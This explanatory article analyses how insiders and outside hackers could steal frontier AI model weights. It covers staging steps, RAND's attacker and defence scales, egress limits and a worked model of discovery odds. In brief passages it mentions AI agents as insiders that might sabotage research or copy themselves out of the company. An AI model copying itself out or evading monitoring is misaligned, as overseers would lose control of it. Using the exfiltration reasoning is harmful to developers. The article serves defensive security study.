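# Theft of frontier AI model weights by an insider working with outside hackers: threat models, cases and controls

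## Model weights, insiders and outside attackers

Model weights are the learned numbers that a trained AI model uses to compute its outputs. A developer chooses the model's structure (its architecture), gives the weights starting values, and runs vast amounts of text and other data through the model while a training procedure adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Anyone with a readable copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

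Weight theft means copying a model's weights without the owner's permission. An outsider might attempt it over the internet, an employee might attempt it alone, or someone with authorised access to the developer's systems might work with an outside hacking operation. No AI developer has publicly confirmed losing a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) to this kind of collaboration, so analysis of it relies mostly on expert judgement and cases from other fields.

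### Why a copy is worth stealing and hard to lock away

Training a frontier model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model below half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. At that price, GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. These are estimates, and more than two years old, but the gap is so wide that even large errors would not close it. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and might be inferred from their structure.

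Apart from money, stolen weights offer thieves a way to use a model without its developer's safeguards. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that thieves can remove the safety training a developer adds before release. A developer that serves a model over the internet can also refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this with a copy that runs on somebody else's machines.

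RAND says only that frontier models reach terabytes in size, citing a 2023 interview in which George Hotz of the hardware company Tiny Corp estimated the size of GPT-4 from outside. Developers do not publish the figure, so every number in circulation is a similar estimate. Storage size is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one takes up, so a hypothetical model with one trillion weights fills two terabytes at two bytes each, or one terabyte at one byte each. That fits on an ordinary external drive, but it is far more data than most employees ever have reason to send out of a company network, which is why RAND counts size as an advantage for the defender.

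Encrypting the file and locking it away protects a model only while nobody is using it. To produce each token of an answer, processors must multiply numbers derived from the user's text by the weights, which requires the weights in readable form. The weights therefore have to be readable wherever the developer trains or serves the model. RAND distinguishes five such places: training, research on large trained models, internal use, the public interface through which customers send requests, and the premises of any separate organisation that runs the model for itself. Thiergart added in May 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' own machines, though she expected developers to scale that back.

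Engineers can build much more secure systems. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design with strictly partitioned systems and data links that carry traffic in only one direction. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and the designers recommend it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general service. Another approach is confidential computing, which uses hardware that keeps data encrypted even during processing. RAND's experts were nearly unanimous in favour of it, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for production.

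The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts the number of people with authorised access to the low tens. Others thought so deep a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Most work does not require reading the full weights, so researchers could use a model through a narrow software interface that never gives them the file. This would resolve part of the disagreement, though some people would still need access to maintain the interface.

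### Who counts as an insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. For weight theft, it is more useful to limit the term to people who currently have authorised access to the systems or premises. This excludes former employees, who may know a great deal about where things are but no longer have access.

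A recruited insider agrees to help thieves, for money or out of conviction. A coerced insider helps under threat. A placed insider took the job on behalf of a foreign intelligence service. An aggrieved insider acts on a grudge, which CISA says can come from a missed promotion or a dismissal, for example, and may find an outside partner late or never. For a defender, these four types differ mainly in when the disloyalty begins. Screening at hiring may catch a placed insider, who is already working for someone else, but the other three may pass it honestly and become disloyal years later.

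If an outsider takes over an employee's account without the employee's knowledge, it is an outside attack, because nobody inside has agreed to help, even though the access logs show the employee's name beside every action. The attacker gets the account's permissions but not the employee's memory, physical presence or ability to answer a colleague's questions about what is going on. Stronger login checks protect against this kind of attack, but background checks and attention to grievances do not. Some controls work against both account takeovers and disloyal staff, and RAND notes that measures against disloyal staff also reduce the risk from attackers who masquerade as staff or control their devices.

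Official usage blurs this distinction somewhat. CISA defines an insider threat as harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", which includes an employee who ignores a security update or sends a document to the wrong address. Such carelessness may well give outside attackers a way in, but it does not make the employee their accomplice. Statistics that count careless employees together with accomplices will overstate how often insiders deliberately turn against their employer.

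Many people with access are not employees. CISA counts contractors and vendors as third-party threats when an organisation has given them some access to its facilities, systems, networks or people. For an AI developer that rents computing power, third parties include the cloud provider's technicians who have physical access to the machines and the administrators who control the software beneath the developer's own. The developer neither hired nor vetted these people. Confidential computing aims to keep a machine's operator, in this case the cloud provider, from reading what the machine processes.

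AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, increasingly have the kind of access that staff have. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) urges the US government to test and monitor the models it deploys as it would human insiders. CISA has revised its insider threat guide for the first time since 2020, and SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) attributes the timing partly to the fast-growing number of agents inside organisations.

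### RAND's scales for attackers and defences

Outside attackers range from hobbyists to major intelligence services. RAND sorted them into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matched each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, designed to stop it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, reprinted both scales unchanged.

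| Level | Attackers (OC) | Team | Time | Budget for the operation | Protection (SL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by better hackers | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| 2 | Individual professionals, and capable groups on low-priority targets | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Can likely thwart most opportunistic professional efforts |
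| 3 | Crime syndicates and industrial spies; also insiders, with fewer resources but significant access | Ten experienced professionals (outside groups) | Several months | Up to $1 million | Can likely thwart crime syndicates or insider threats |
| 4 | Standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Can likely thwart most such operations |
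| 5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Could plausibly claim to thwart most such operations |

The figures are points on a continuum. An operation belongs to a class if it is roughly as capable as the team described, whatever it spends. The defensive claim is weaker at the highest level, since a system at SL4 "can likely" stop most operations of its class, while a system at SL5 could only plausibly be claimed to do so. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

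RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates in OC3 because robust defence against either costs about the same. A disgruntled researcher and a team of ten professional hackers have little in common, and the measures against them only partly overlap, so the SL3 benchmark includes both sets. RAND also warns that SL2 does not cover insiders at all, although they are among the biggest risks to a system protected at that level.

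Insiders acting alone belong at OC3, but a state that also has an insider belongs at OC4 or OC5. Each RAND class includes all the capacities of those below it, and the teams at OC4 and OC5 include specialists in human intelligence gathering, which means obtaining secrets through people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly place planted operatives at level 4 of their parallel scale for research ideas, where the main defence is to divide information so that no single person can reach all of it. They acknowledge that detecting such people remains difficult.

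A criminal group of ten working with a willing engineer inside the company does not fit neatly into RAND's classes. The operation's money and headcount match OC3, but OC3 is defined as either an outside group with no prior access or an insider with much less expertise than such a group. Together, the group and the engineer have both access and expertise. SL3 includes measures against each of them separately, but those measures may not stop the two working together. This case is a good candidate for adapting the classes, which RAND invites readers to do when a threat does not fit them.

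### Combined campaigns and the five staging steps

A combined campaign is a theft attempt in which an insider and an outside operation each supply something the other lacks. The insider may bring knowledge of the systems, permissions or physical presence. The outside operation may bring specialist skills, staff who can work for months, and somewhere to receive and run the model. The nearest official term is CISA's "collusive threats", where one or more insiders collaborate with an external actor to compromise an organisation. That term is broader, because it would also cover an insider theft in which an employee does all the copying and the outside partner only buys the model. A break-in with a stolen password is not a combined campaign, because the password's owner is a victim.

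Any theft of weights, combined or not, has to get through five staging steps:

1. **Learn where the weights are.** A large developer runs many systems, and only some of them hold a full copy.
2. **Reach them.** The thieves have to get from wherever they start to a machine or account that can touch the weights.
3. **Obtain a readable copy.** An encrypted file without its key is worthless, and permission to put questions to a model is not permission to read its numbers.
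4. **Move it out.** Security specialists call this exfiltration: the transfer of stolen data out of the owner's systems, in this case probably terabytes of it.
5. **Be able to run it.** This takes computing power, the architecture and people who know how to put them together.

RAND's catalogue of attacks mostly covers the middle of this sequence, from reaching the weights to exfiltrating them. The first step belongs on the list because an insider's ordinary working knowledge matters there, and the last because a thief who cannot run the model gains very little.

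The thieves must complete every step, so blocking any one step stops the theft. Blocking a step is hard because the defender must close every route through it. RAND gives the example of a well-protected system whose owner keeps a less secure copy of the weights elsewhere; thieves who find that copy don't need to breach the protected system. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that real campaigns typically combine several kinds of attack, in sequence or at the same time.

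Some defences slow a step down instead of preventing it. For the fourth step, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme to stretch covert exfiltration from minutes and hours to days and years. Those durations are the designers' goal, not measurements from a real theft, but they show why time is a sensible unit for comparing how much an insider speeds up a theft with how much a control delays it.

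### Distillation and the theft of research ideas

People also speak of "stealing a model" when nobody has taken any weights. In distillation, someone sends many questions to a model through its public interface, collects the answers and trains a second model to imitate them. The second model has its own weights but behaves more or less like the original. RAND includes distillation and model extraction among its 38 kinds of attack because it covers mimicry as well as theft. When studying combined campaigns, it is better to separate the two, because distillation needs no intrusion and no insider. The defences against it, such as limits on how many requests one customer can make, protect the public interface rather than the weights file.

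Thieves can also target research ideas, meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these algorithmic insights. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. While stolen weights give a thief one working model at once, a stolen idea can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it.

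Ideas are also much harder to contain than weights, because they are spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Thiergart observed that some amount to a couple of lines of code. An insider can memorise such an idea and leave with it, without outside help. Nobody can memorise terabytes of weights, so an insider who wants them has to find a way to transfer them.

The two kinds of theft partly overlap. An engineer who remembers the architecture already has part of what the fifth step requires, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the ideas that went into them. A developer may still reasonably protect its weights and its ideas to different standards. They give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas because it judges the weights the more likely target.

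## What expert threat analyses conclude

Public knowledge of how thieves might take a frontier model's weights comes mainly from asking experts what they think is possible. RAND's 2024 report is the most complete of these analyses, and later work, from a draft security standard to a fictional scenario, uses its classes of attacker and levels of protection. Nearly all the numbers in these analyses are informed guesses rather than measurements, so it matters who made them, what question those people were answering, and whether the analyses reached their conclusions independently.

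### Whom RAND asked and what it counted

RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six were government information security specialists, six were prominent figures in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and only two specialised in insider threats.

The team combined the interviews with published sources into a list of 38 attack vectors, or distinct methods that could bring a thief closer to the weights. It found evidence that attackers had successfully used most of them against real digital systems. A method without such evidence could qualify if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts said that real cases existed but remained secret. The list is therefore a guide to the methods attackers can use, but it does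 not show how often they use them.

RAND sorted the vectors into nine categories and noted where its experts' opinions on feasibility converged.

| Category | Vectors | Opinions on feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Little variation |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Little variation |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Little variation |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Little variation |
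| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Agreement that the uncertainty is large |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Very varied |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Very varied |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Very varied |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Very varied |

People with authorised access matter most in the human intelligence category, which includes insiders who cooperate or act under threat, and candidates whom an adversary places in a job. The supply chain category also covers vendors who hold a developer's information. RAND adds that insider risk spans many of the categories. Someone who works in the building or knows the systems can make other kinds of attack easier too.

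The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that developers should put significant effort into reducing it. They did not agree on a probability for that risk or on how feasible the individual attacks are. Their answers varied widely in four categories of attack, which include human intelligence and contain 18 of the 38 vectors.

### What a feasibility score means

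RAND estimated how likely a single operation by each class of attacker would be to carry out each attack vector, and scored it from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). Experts gave initial estimates, suggested changes to the draft scores, and then debated them at workshops. Because most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, RAND calls the scores a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not averages. It disregarded an expert's view when existing evidence directly contradicted it, for example when an expert called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out several times.

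In the press release for the report, RAND (2024) said that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine learning stack, the layers of software that train and run it, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. A gap of that size is believable, but the example involves no insider and comes from the AI-specific category, where most experts agreed that they were very unsure.

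For these scores, RAND told its experts to imagine an average technology company with only the basic protections of SL1, plus any specific defence that the attack targeted. A frontier developer with better security should therefore be harder to attack than the scores suggest. RAND also counted an attack as successful if it helped the thief towards the weights, even if several more attacks had to follow. The scores reflect attackers' willingness as well as their ability, so a method scores lower if the attacker would find it too costly or risky.

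RAND points out that repeated attempts raise the odds that an attack succeeds. If ten groups independently try an attack with a 15% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. The scores helped determine which protections each security level requires. A measure against a particular attack is required starting at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1. If a score of 1 covers anything up to 20%, as the press release seems to imply, a system could meet its level and still lack protection against an attack that would probably succeed for at least one of many groups, even though each group would probably fail. The scores did not fully determine the levels, though, and the experts' later advice on the levels may have closed some of these gaps.

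A theft that needs several successes in a row is less likely to work than any one of its steps. If it takes five steps, each with an independent 50% chance, the whole attempt works about 3% of the time. If an insider's help makes two of the steps certain, the chance rises to 12.5%, four times as high, even though the other three are as hard as before. These figures are invented, but they show why scores for single vectors aren't enough to judge the danger of a combined campaign. RAND says its scores leave out attackers' ability to combine vectors. Its experts' views on this influenced only the security levels, and only indirectly.

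OC3 includes both crime syndicates and disgruntled employees. Each OC3 score describes whichever member of the class is best at that attack, so one score may describe a gang and the next an employee. No single member could match every score in the column, but a gang with an employee's help might come close. The scores may therefore happen to describe a combined campaign better than they describe either attacker alone, at least when each attack vector is considered separately.

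The scores are also more than two years old, and RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national security programme, the report's first author, Nevo, expects AI models to make attackers with few resources more capable. If he is right, the scores for amateurs and small groups are probably the most out of date.

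### Why research ideas leak more easily

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published an analysis applying the same framework to research ideas. They identified 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories, and defined five security levels for ideas, each building on the one below. A developer must first protect the underlying models to a suitable standard, then add the measures for ideas. Under the framework, developers decide which ideas are worth protecting.

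A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to give an idea away, and many leaks don't require a disloyal employee. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify accidental disclosure by employees, in casual talk or a conference presentation, as a major risk that technical controls alone cannot address. Participants in their study rated human intelligence gathering and exploiting weaknesses in a developer's staffing and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

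That rating may apply to parts of a weight theft, though not to the weights file itself. The location of a developer's weights and a model's architecture are both small pieces of information, so the first and last staging steps could be nearly as exposed as research ideas.

The first two security levels for ideas are ordinary good practice, and the third adds measures such as formal classification of information and an insider-threat programme. The fourth and fifth would require isolated facilities, vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communication, some of which may be impossible without government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for ideas than for weights, because people share ideas in conversation, and protecting those conversations means restricting much more of their daily work.

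### What the SL5 Task Force assumes about staff

The SL5 (Security Level 5) Task Force is a non-profit group formed in March 2025 to prepare AI developers for attacks by the most capable states. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a project with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers. It lists insider security as one of the four parts of SL5, alongside cyber, physical and supply chain security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, sets out the group's threat model.

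The attackers in this threat model are the top-priority state operations that RAND calls OC5. The group mainly has in mind a developer close to fully automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that, at that stage, a frontier model is valuable more for the research it does inside the company than for sales to customers, and that rival states have strong reasons to steal it. The draft is meant to protect the weights, research, software, and the models' inputs and outputs from theft, tampering and disruption.

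Thiergart and colleagues design as though background checks will miss some disloyal employees, but they do not estimate how many there might be. Their vetting scheme imitates the disclosure form for US government security clearances, but a private employer can consult only the sources the law allows. They consider this the strongest approximation of a government clearance that a company can feasibly achieve, but still call private vetting "inherently limited." The first open question they list is whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5, or whether governments must share information or create new legal powers.

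The draft bars even people with the highest internal clearance from being alone in the most sensitive areas, and it requires a second person to approve sensitive operations on weights, a rule known as two-party authorisation. Thiergart and colleagues say that this reduces the risk from any single compromised person. The rule offers less protection if two people collude, so the US government guidance that the draft builds on suggests rotating the duty to make collusion less likely. The draft also requires a physical limit on the data that can leave the systems holding the weights, in the hope that this will prevent a theft even if the other measures fail.

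The draft's threat model lists insiders and network intrusion as separate ways in and does not estimate what they could achieve together. A state at OC5 would presumably use both, so the draft implicitly covers combined campaigns. Thiergart and colleagues also describe a distinct form of insider threat, in which AI models try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company. They note that many defences against states would also help against such models, and leave measures specific to them for a later revision.

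### The theft in AI 2027

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop. In the scenario, Chinese intelligence spends several years infiltrating OpenBrain, a fictional American developer, and in February 2027 its hackers use an insider's privileged access to steal the weights of Agent-2, the company's most advanced model. A monitoring system detects the unusual transfer, but the thieves get away with a full copy.

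The active part of the theft takes less than two hours, but it follows years of infiltration. A defender who watched only for those last two hours would have very little time to react. The scenario is consistent with RAND's scale, since OpenBrain has reached SL3 by then, a level not designed to stop a state. Russia also tries to steal the model and fails, partly because it has not infiltrated the right places. In this story, inside help separates the thief who succeeds from the one who fails, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose that outcome, so it is not evidence that real thefts would go the same way.

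They also leave open whether the insider is friendly, coerced or unwitting. If the insider is unwitting, the theft is an outside attack rather than a combined campaign.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a hypothetical crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. They call prediction on this subject an impossible task and say their forecast is much less well grounded after 2026. In a note added to AI 2027 in November 2025, they explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work), and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The date of the theft in the scenario depends on how fast AI improves, so it is just as uncertain.

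### The forecast behind the scenario

RAND attached no percentage or time limit to its security levels. Dean (2025), a co-author of the scenario, added both in *Security Forecast*, where a system meets a level if it has a 95% chance of resisting an attempt by the corresponding class of attacker to steal frontier weights in under two months.

This is clearer than RAND's wording and easier to test, but less reassuring than it sounds. If a system exactly at the threshold faces six independent attempts in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. A theft that takes three months does not count against the system. Dean chose the time limit for a scenario in which AI advances so quickly that a model loses much of its value within months. If progress is slower, thefts that take longer matter more.

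The two-month limit also makes security depend on how fast thieves can copy data. Dean projects a ten-terabyte model for April 2027, which thieves would have to copy at an average of five terabytes a month. Not all of his figures for earlier dates fit the limit. For December 2026 he pairs an eight-terabyte model with a rate of 2.5 terabytes a month, at which copying would take more than three months.

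Dean makes a larger slip when he compares weights with research ideas. He says that stealing a month's most important ideas requires around a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but the amounts he gives, one kilobyte and two terabytes, differ by a factor of about two billion. The correction strengthens his case that ideas are harder to protect, though the difficulty does not scale in proportion to file size.

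Dean judged that in December 2024 the leading American AI startups met only the second security level for weights, mainly because of insiders. He assumed that about 1,000 employees could interact with the weights in their daily research. He expected the leading developer to reach the third level by the end of 2026 and the fifth a year later, with heavy government support.

In the scenario, OpenBrain closes many of its fastest outbound connections after the theft. With this egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a protected network in a given time, a similar theft would take more than three months. Someone who commented on the scenario before its release has since become less optimistic about such limits, because developers seem to be moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and thieves may be able to compress the weights more than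 the scenario allows. The commenter guessed that China would probably have stolen the weights again.

That is one person's opinion, but the arithmetic is sound. Under a fixed transfer rate limit, copying time is proportional to the amount of data, so a limit that delays a ten-terabyte theft by 90 days delays a one-terabyte theft by nine days. A developer that sets its limit based on the size of today's model would have to lower it whenever the valuable part of the model gets smaller to keep the same delay.

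### What the polls asked

Dean based several of his forecasts partly on anonymous polls at two AI security workshops. At the first, in Berkeley in November 2024, 27 of 30 participants answered:

- Twenty-one agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed.
- Seventeen agreed that no AI company would achieve SL5 for its weights without both legal pressure and government assistance.
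- Fifteen doubted that the US government could bring a whole frontier development effort up to SL5 in less than six months, even with a budget of more than $100 billion.

In the first result, 78% is the share of respondents who thought theft more likely than not, rather than the probability of theft. Respondents were not asked how much more likely they thought it was. People who attend AI security workshops probably also worry about the subject more than other security professionals do.

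The second poll, of ten participants on a video call in January 2025, did ask for probabilities. The group gave a 51% chance that 200 top researchers on a US government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the project selected its staff to avoid this. The figure for a Chinese project was 32%. The group also gave a 47% chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027, and a 42% chance that Stargate, OpenAI's planned computing cluster, or one of similar size would meet SL5 before 2028.

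If these poll results are averages, a single participant who changed an answer from 25% to 75% would shift the result by five points. Dean also adjusted two of the results upwards to fit his scenario, in which the government discovers the theft within a month and the leading American project reaches the fifth level around the end of 2027. He explains both changes, but the polls can't independently support those parts of his scenario.

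The poll answers suggest that people in the field expect a state to steal a model and think spies are hard to keep out. None of the published questions covered how a theft would happen, so the polls don't show whether respondents expect those spies to take part.

### Missing base rates and shared sources

No developer has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights by an insider working with outside hackers, so forecasters lack their usual starting point, a base rate from comparable past cases. RAND argues that a count of known attacks would be misleading anyway. Most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. States also develop methods that outsiders learn about only years later, and they reuse their tools, so each additional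 attack costs them far less than the first.

If secrecy explains the absence of public cases, that absence should not reassure anyone, but it also leaves the public unable to distinguish many hidden thefts from none. Some of RAND's interviewees may know which is closer to the truth, but readers cannot check. The scores may also be biased in both directions. Unknown attack methods would make them too low, but they are too high for a well-defended developer because they assume an ordinary company with basic protection.

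The analyses share contributors and source material, so their agreement counts for less than it would if they were independent. Brass-Gershovich and five colleagues adapted the framework in RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which two of them, Sella Nevo and Henry Bradley, had helped to write. The SL5 Task Force took its name and its definition of the attacker from the same report. The RAND report and the task force's draft standard both acknowledge Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud. The chief executive of Irregular, an AI security company, co-wrote the RAND report, according to the company's page about it, and the task force thanks two of his colleagues.

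The four analyses drew on many of the same experts, so their shared belief that insiders are a serious danger should count as closer to one body of expert opinion than to four independent findings. This overlap does not show that the conclusions are wrong. Few people have defended a frontier developer or studied state hacking from the inside, so any serious study would consult many of the same ones. RAND and Thiergart and colleagues both state that the people they thank do not necessarily endorse everything in the documents. The exercises and polls behind AI 2027 add the most new material, but two of the three questions in the larger poll were about reaching SL5, a level that RAND had defined.

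## Which steps an insider shortens and which remain

An insider saves thieves time mainly before the copying starts. Someone who works for the developer may know where the weights are and have permission to reach them, but a two-terabyte file takes just as long to cross a given network connection whoever sends it. An insider therefore shortens a combined campaign more when preparation would take up a larger share of the thieves' time. The insider also reduces the thieves' risk of being caught, by an amount that depends on how well the defender monitors preparation and transfer.

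### Finding and reaching the weights

After breaking in, outside hackers have to find out which of a large company's systems hold a full copy of the weights and which accounts can access them. Each search gives the defender a chance to notice an account behaving unlike its owner. An employee may already know this from earlier work, so there may be no search for the logs to record. Monitoring is probably less effective against an insider at this step than at any later step inside the company.

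The insider's knowledge may still be partial or out of date, since a researcher may know only the cluster they use, and developers move their models around. A defender can also make the location much less useful to know. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues propose confining weights to "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that each sit inside a single building, so thieves who know which building holds the weights would still have to get into it.

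An outside team usually starts from an unimportant machine or account and works towards the important ones, which can take months. An insider may already have the right permission. Access varies widely between jobs, though, and an employee with no access to the training systems might save the team only the work of gaining a first foothold.

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues isolate the protected network completely from the outside world. This leaves remote hackers far fewer ways in and makes an insider with physical access more valuable to them. The draft therefore adds rules about people. Anyone without the highest internal clearance, including suppliers' staff, needs a constant escort in the protected areas, and everything they do there is logged. An insider without that clearance would have to act in front of a witness.

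An insider may also find out that the security team is asking questions and warn the outside hackers, who can then go quiet before investigators reach them. Telling few people about an investigation reduces this risk but conflicts with other good advice. Thiergart and colleagues want information security, physical security, personnel, legal and human resources staff to pool what they know about possible insiders, and to suspend access when warning signs appear. Pooling makes it easier to connect a grievance with an odd login, but each added department is another place from which a warning could leak.

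### Obtaining a readable copy and moving it out

To read an encrypted copy of the weights, an outside team needs either the key or access to a system where the model is in use. Some administrators have one or the other as part of their job, but most employees have neither, so many potential insiders would save the thieves little time at this step.

A developer can make getting access to the weights slow even for administrators. The SL5 draft calls for a strict form of confidential computing, which decrypts the weights only inside the AI chip. Only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave. Two people must approve a sensitive operation on weights, and at least one must be a custodian with the highest clearance. Each request gives an honest colleague a reason to ask what it is for. Commercial AI chips do not yet meet all the draft's requirements,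 so for now developers have to rely more on the approvals.

An insider does not make the network any faster. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain the logic of an egress limit in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. Ryan Greenblatt had set out the idea for model weights in February 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. An insider with the right permissions might be able to raise a limit that exists only as a software setting, but the physical limit in the SL5 draft avoids this weakness.

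Because the file is so large, this is also the step where a defender has the most to detect. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, formally analyzes this step with an inside party who controls everything the server sends and an outside party who controls the questions it receives. This closely resembles a combined campaign, except that the inside party could also be a hacked server. The analysis excludes physical theft, for which an employee's presence would matter most.

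### What an insider costs the thieves

The outside team has to find a willing person, or place one in a job and wait. RAND's feasibility scores for bribery, extortion and planted candidates don't include durations, so any figure for recruitment time is a guess. Most of this work happens outside the developer's network, where the developer's monitoring can't detect it.

An employee the thieves approach may refuse and report them. A failed break-in attempt may look like the thousands of others that a large company receives every day, but an employee who reports an approach gives investigators a witness and a reason to look harder at everything else. The thieves face this risk at the beginning, before they have gained anything.

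If the insider agrees, they and the outside hackers have to communicate. Their messages, meetings and payments create evidence that an employee acting alone or an ordinary intrusion would not, and investigators who find one partner may then find the other. The insider can also lose their nerve halfway through. The employee risks arrest, while an outside team in another country may risk little more than losing its access.

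### A simple model of time and discovery

These gains and costs are easier to compare in a simple model. Let T be the length of the campaign in days. It is the sum of the steps that have to happen one after another, and steps that run alongside others add nothing to it. The thieves can acquire computing power while they are still looking for the weights, for instance, so the fifth step need not count towards T. Suppose also that the defender has the same small chance h of discovering and stopping the campaign every day. The chance that the thieves stay unnoticed for all T days is then

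exp(−hT)

where exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Doubling the length of a campaign squares the chance. Thieves who have a 50% chance of lasting 100 days have a 25% chance of lasting 200.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same model, but only for the transfer. It divides the file's size by the transfer rate to get the transfer time in days, T, and gives the defender a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day, so the thieves' chance of success is (1 − p)^T. When p is small, the two formulas give almost identical answers. The paper assumes the thieves have already broken into the server, so its calculation leaves out the preparation that an insider shortens.

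All the inputs in this example are invented. An outside team needs 60 days to find the weights, 90 to reach them and 45 to obtain a readable copy, or 195 days of preparation. With an insider, the same steps take 5, 25 and 15 days, or 45 in total. The model fills two terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits. If transfers are capped at 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second, moving the model takes 1.6 million seconds, or 18.5 days. With a cap of 1 megabit per second, it takes 185 days. The chance of discovery is 0.5% a day throughout.

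| Egress limit | Insider | Preparation (days) | Transfer (days) | Total (days) | Chance of staying unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | No | 195 | 18.5 | 213.5 | 34% |
| 10 Mbit/s | Yes | 45 | 18.5 | 63.5 | 73% |
| 1 Mbit/s | No | 195 | 185 | 380 | 15% |
| 1 Mbit/s | Yes | 45 | 185 | 230 | 32% |

The insider saves 150 days under either cap. That is 70% of the campaign under the looser cap but only 39% under the tighter one, where the thieves spend much of their time on a transfer that the insider cannot speed up. The chance of staying unnoticed roughly doubles in both cases (by a factor of exp(0.005 × 150), or 2.1), because in this model only the number of days saved matters. The tighter cap therefore leaves the insider's relative benefit unchanged, but it lowers the chance of staying unnoticed enough that thieves with an insider under the tighter cap are slightly more likely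 to be noticed than thieves without one under the looser cap.

The same calculation can include the drawbacks of using an insider. If the 45 days leave out recruitment, and the defender is as likely to discover the campaign during recruitment as at any other time, five months of recruitment would cancel the whole gain. If a reported approach ends the campaign, the thieves are better off without an insider once the chance of a report exceeds about 53%. If two people have to approve access to the weights, the thieves may need to recruit both. If each has a 30% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that neither does is 49%, which removes nearly all the advantage.

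Contact between the partners could also raise the daily chance of discovery. Under the looser cap, that chance would have to more than triple, to about 1.7%, before the insider became a net burden. Under the tighter cap, a rise to 0.83% would be enough, because the partners have to keep their secret for much longer.

A developer could also keep the looser cap and monitor the transfer more closely. In this model, the thieves' risk during the transfer depends only on the number of days it takes multiplied by the daily chance of discovery. Making discovery ten times more likely each day therefore has the same effect as tightening the cap tenfold, which makes the transfer take ten times as long. With an insider and the looser cap, raising the daily chance of discovery during the transfer from 0.5% to 5% cuts the thieves' overall chance of success from 73% to 32%, the same reduction as the tighter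 cap achieves.

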